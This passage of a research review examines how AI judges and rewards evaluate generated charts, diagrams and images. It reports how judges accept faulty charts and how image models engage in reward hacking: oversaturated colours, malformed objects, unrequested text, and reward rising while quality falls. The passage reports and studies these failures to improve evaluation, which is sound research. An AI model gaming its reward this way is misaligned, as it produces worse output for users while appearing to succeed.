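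Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a score measures what its name suggests. *SciFig* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic scoring system for diagrams of research methods, whose scores correlated with the judgments of 60 experts at up to 0.92. But for "completeness and correctness", diagrams by the papers' own authors scored 6.4 out of 10, while diagrams from three AI systems scored between 7.0 and 7.5.

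For this part of the score, AI models tried to answer 50 yes-or-no questions about each method using only the diagram. Authors often leave details out of a diagram because the text explains them, so a more crowded diagram could score higher without being more correct.

### Checking AI judges against people

Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers often use a vision-language model as the judge and compare a sample of its answers with people's. For *IGENBENCH*, Tang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and three computer science undergraduates answer the same yes-or-no questions about infographics. The correlation between the model's scores and the students' was 0.90, which Tang and colleagues describe as strong agreement with "expert annotators".

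This correlation comes from average scores on 100 random samples of 25 examples each. Averages can hide mistakes, because wrongly passing one item and wrongly failing another cancel out. On individual questions, Gemini and the students always agreed about the order of the data, but they disagreed on 12% of the questions about whether sizes and positions matched the values, mostly because Gemini missed subtle errors.

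The comparison can't reveal errors that the students also missed. Suppose 10 of 100 bars are wrong and the students flag 5 of them. An AI judge that flags the same 5 agrees with the students on all 100 bars. A better judge that flags all 10 agrees with them on only 95 and appears to have raised 5 false alarms, so a developer who chose the judge with higher agreement would pick the worse one.

Tang and colleagues found that AI judges from three companies ranked the ten image models in nearly the same order. This makes favouritism towards one company's models unlikely, but all three judges could still miss the same incorrect bars in a chart.

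Planting errors avoids this circularity because the researchers know the right answer before anyone looks. Wu and colleagues did this for their pairs by having an AI model change one thing in each chart's code. But the experts then removed ambiguous pairs and those with several flaws, keeping 1,003 of 5,180, so they may have discarded the errors that were hardest to see.

On the copies and edits, where experts had labelled each chart as acceptable or faulty, AI judges often accepted faulty charts:

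| AI judge | Faulty copies rejected | Sound copies rejected | Faulty edits rejected | Sound edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 6% | 64% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 35% | 70% | 9% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 9% | 2% | 33% | 23% |
| Average of 26 models | 50% | 25% | 42% | 18% |

If a developer used Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts as a reward, 36% of faulty edits would receive the same reward as sound ones. Training a model to judge pictures doesn't necessarily help it catch errors. LLaVA-Critic-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further as a critic, rejected only 9% of faulty copies, while the original model rejected 33%.

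As a judge, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 84% of faulty edits when it was shown four examples first, up from 64%. Wu and colleagues don't report how many good edits it rejected after seeing the examples, so it may only have become stricter. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges would probably do better.

### What image models learned to exploit

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking as what happens when training raises the reward but people judge the images to be worse. This has happened repeatedly with image models, even when the faults are easy for people to see.

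In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with several common rewards. Each reward led to its own bias. For example, HPS, a reward model based on human preferences, encouraged oversaturated colours. All of them also allowed malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets. On 202 pairs of pictures, HPS scored the flawless one higher only 53% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

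The researchers then used about 200 example pictures to make a detector for malformed objects and added it to the reward. The HPS-trained model's realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its attractiveness score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, so a reward based only on attractiveness would not have favored this change.

Ban and colleagues had similar trouble with their 5 million votes. When they trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on preferences alone, the reward kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. They therefore added a checklist of what each prompt required, averaging 18 questions. The best version trained this way still repeatedly added garbled text that nobody had requested and made illustrations look more like photographs.

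They dealt with these faults through a veto, which cancels any positive preference reward for a picture with one of them but gives no bonus for avoiding them. An AI judge preferred the resulting model's pictures to the original model's 63% of the time, compared with 53% when they gave a bonus for avoiding the faults instead. The final model, which combined versions trained with and without the veto, gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, so voters would choose its picture over the original model's about 60% of the time.

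That result shows that people liked the pictures better, but the voters could have missed the same subtle errors as the people whose votes trained the reward model. Among seven models that Tang and colleagues compared, GPT-Image-1.5 ranked first on the same leaderboard but third in their own results for accuracy on infographics. Arena's voters judge many kinds of picture, so the difference doesn't prove that they overlooked errors, but it does mean that a high rank there is weak evidence that a model makes accurate charts.

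No published experiment seems to have tested whether training on human votes makes wrong values in charts more common. Ban and colleagues filtered out requests for slides and image edits. Chart researchers often have no votes to train on. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), for example, ruled out one method of preference training in *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision* because preference data for their task wasn't readily available.

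Researchers trained models to write an answer to a question about a table, along with code for a matching chart. AI judges scored the answer, the code and the chart, and the reward also depended on whether the code ran. For the larger model, the average score for chart correctness rose from 2.94 to 4.03 out of 5, but the share of written answers that were right rose only from 29% to 35%. This gap is a reason to check the plotted values separately, though it doesn't prove reward hacking, because a chart can be correct when the answer beside it is wrong.

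Two people also rated the charts, and their scores for chart correctness correlated with the automatic scores at 0.88. According to Rahman and colleagues, the raters' guide covered label clarity, colour, font size and overall appeal. Checking these would not reveal a plausible but wrong value.

### Rewards computed from the data

When the source data are available, developers can check charts without relying on human reviewers to spot errors. A program can run the plotting code, read the values it plots and compare them with the source data. A chart that shows 7.8 instead of 8.7 then loses reward even if it looks convincing.

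*Chart-RVR* (2025) uses this kind of reward to train models to read charts. The model turns a chart into a table, and a program counts the column headers and cells that match the true ones. In a table with 12 rows and two columns, one wrong value loses 1/24 of the points for cells. That may be enough to discourage the error if the model's other attempts are equally good, because training methods like the one Rahman and colleagues used compare several attempts and scale up small differences between them. If the reward also includes points for appearance, a prettier chart could easily make up for the loss.

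Rewards for drawing charts often measure things other than factual accuracy. The scoring program in *MM-ReCoder* (2026) compares a chart's type, layout, text and colours with those of a reference chart, but not its data values. A chart with overlapping text can still get a perfect score, so *MM-ReCoder* adds an AI judge that also scores data and clarity. *ChartEditor* (2025) rewards code that runs and a picture that looks right, and *REChart* (2026) averages scores for code, structure and appearance. *CharTide* (2026) comes closer to checking facts because it asks a model small, objective questions about the chart instead of asking for one overall score.

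Image models produce no plotting code, so a program has to read the finished picture before checking it. When Ban and colleagues trained a second image model, Ideogram 4, its lettering got worse, so they added a reward for text. A vision-language model transcribes the text in the picture without seeing the prompt, and a program looks for the requested words in the transcript. This would penalize a missing 8.7, but if the image model swapped the labels 8.7 and 7.8, both numbers would still be in the transcript and the picture could get the full reward.

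Computed rewards also depend on the reference being right for the question. If the reference table contains yearly totals but the user needed averages, the reward will favour the wrong chart every time.

Edited photographs have no data table, but developers can use the original photograph in training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* trains a model to edit its own slightly damaged output the way a fixed copy of the model would edit the clean original. This needs no human ratings, and it uses an AI judge only to decide when an improved version of the model should replace the fixed copy. The method should reduce the damage that accumulates over repeated edits, but if the copy tends to change road signs even when editing a clean photograph, the model will learn to do the same.
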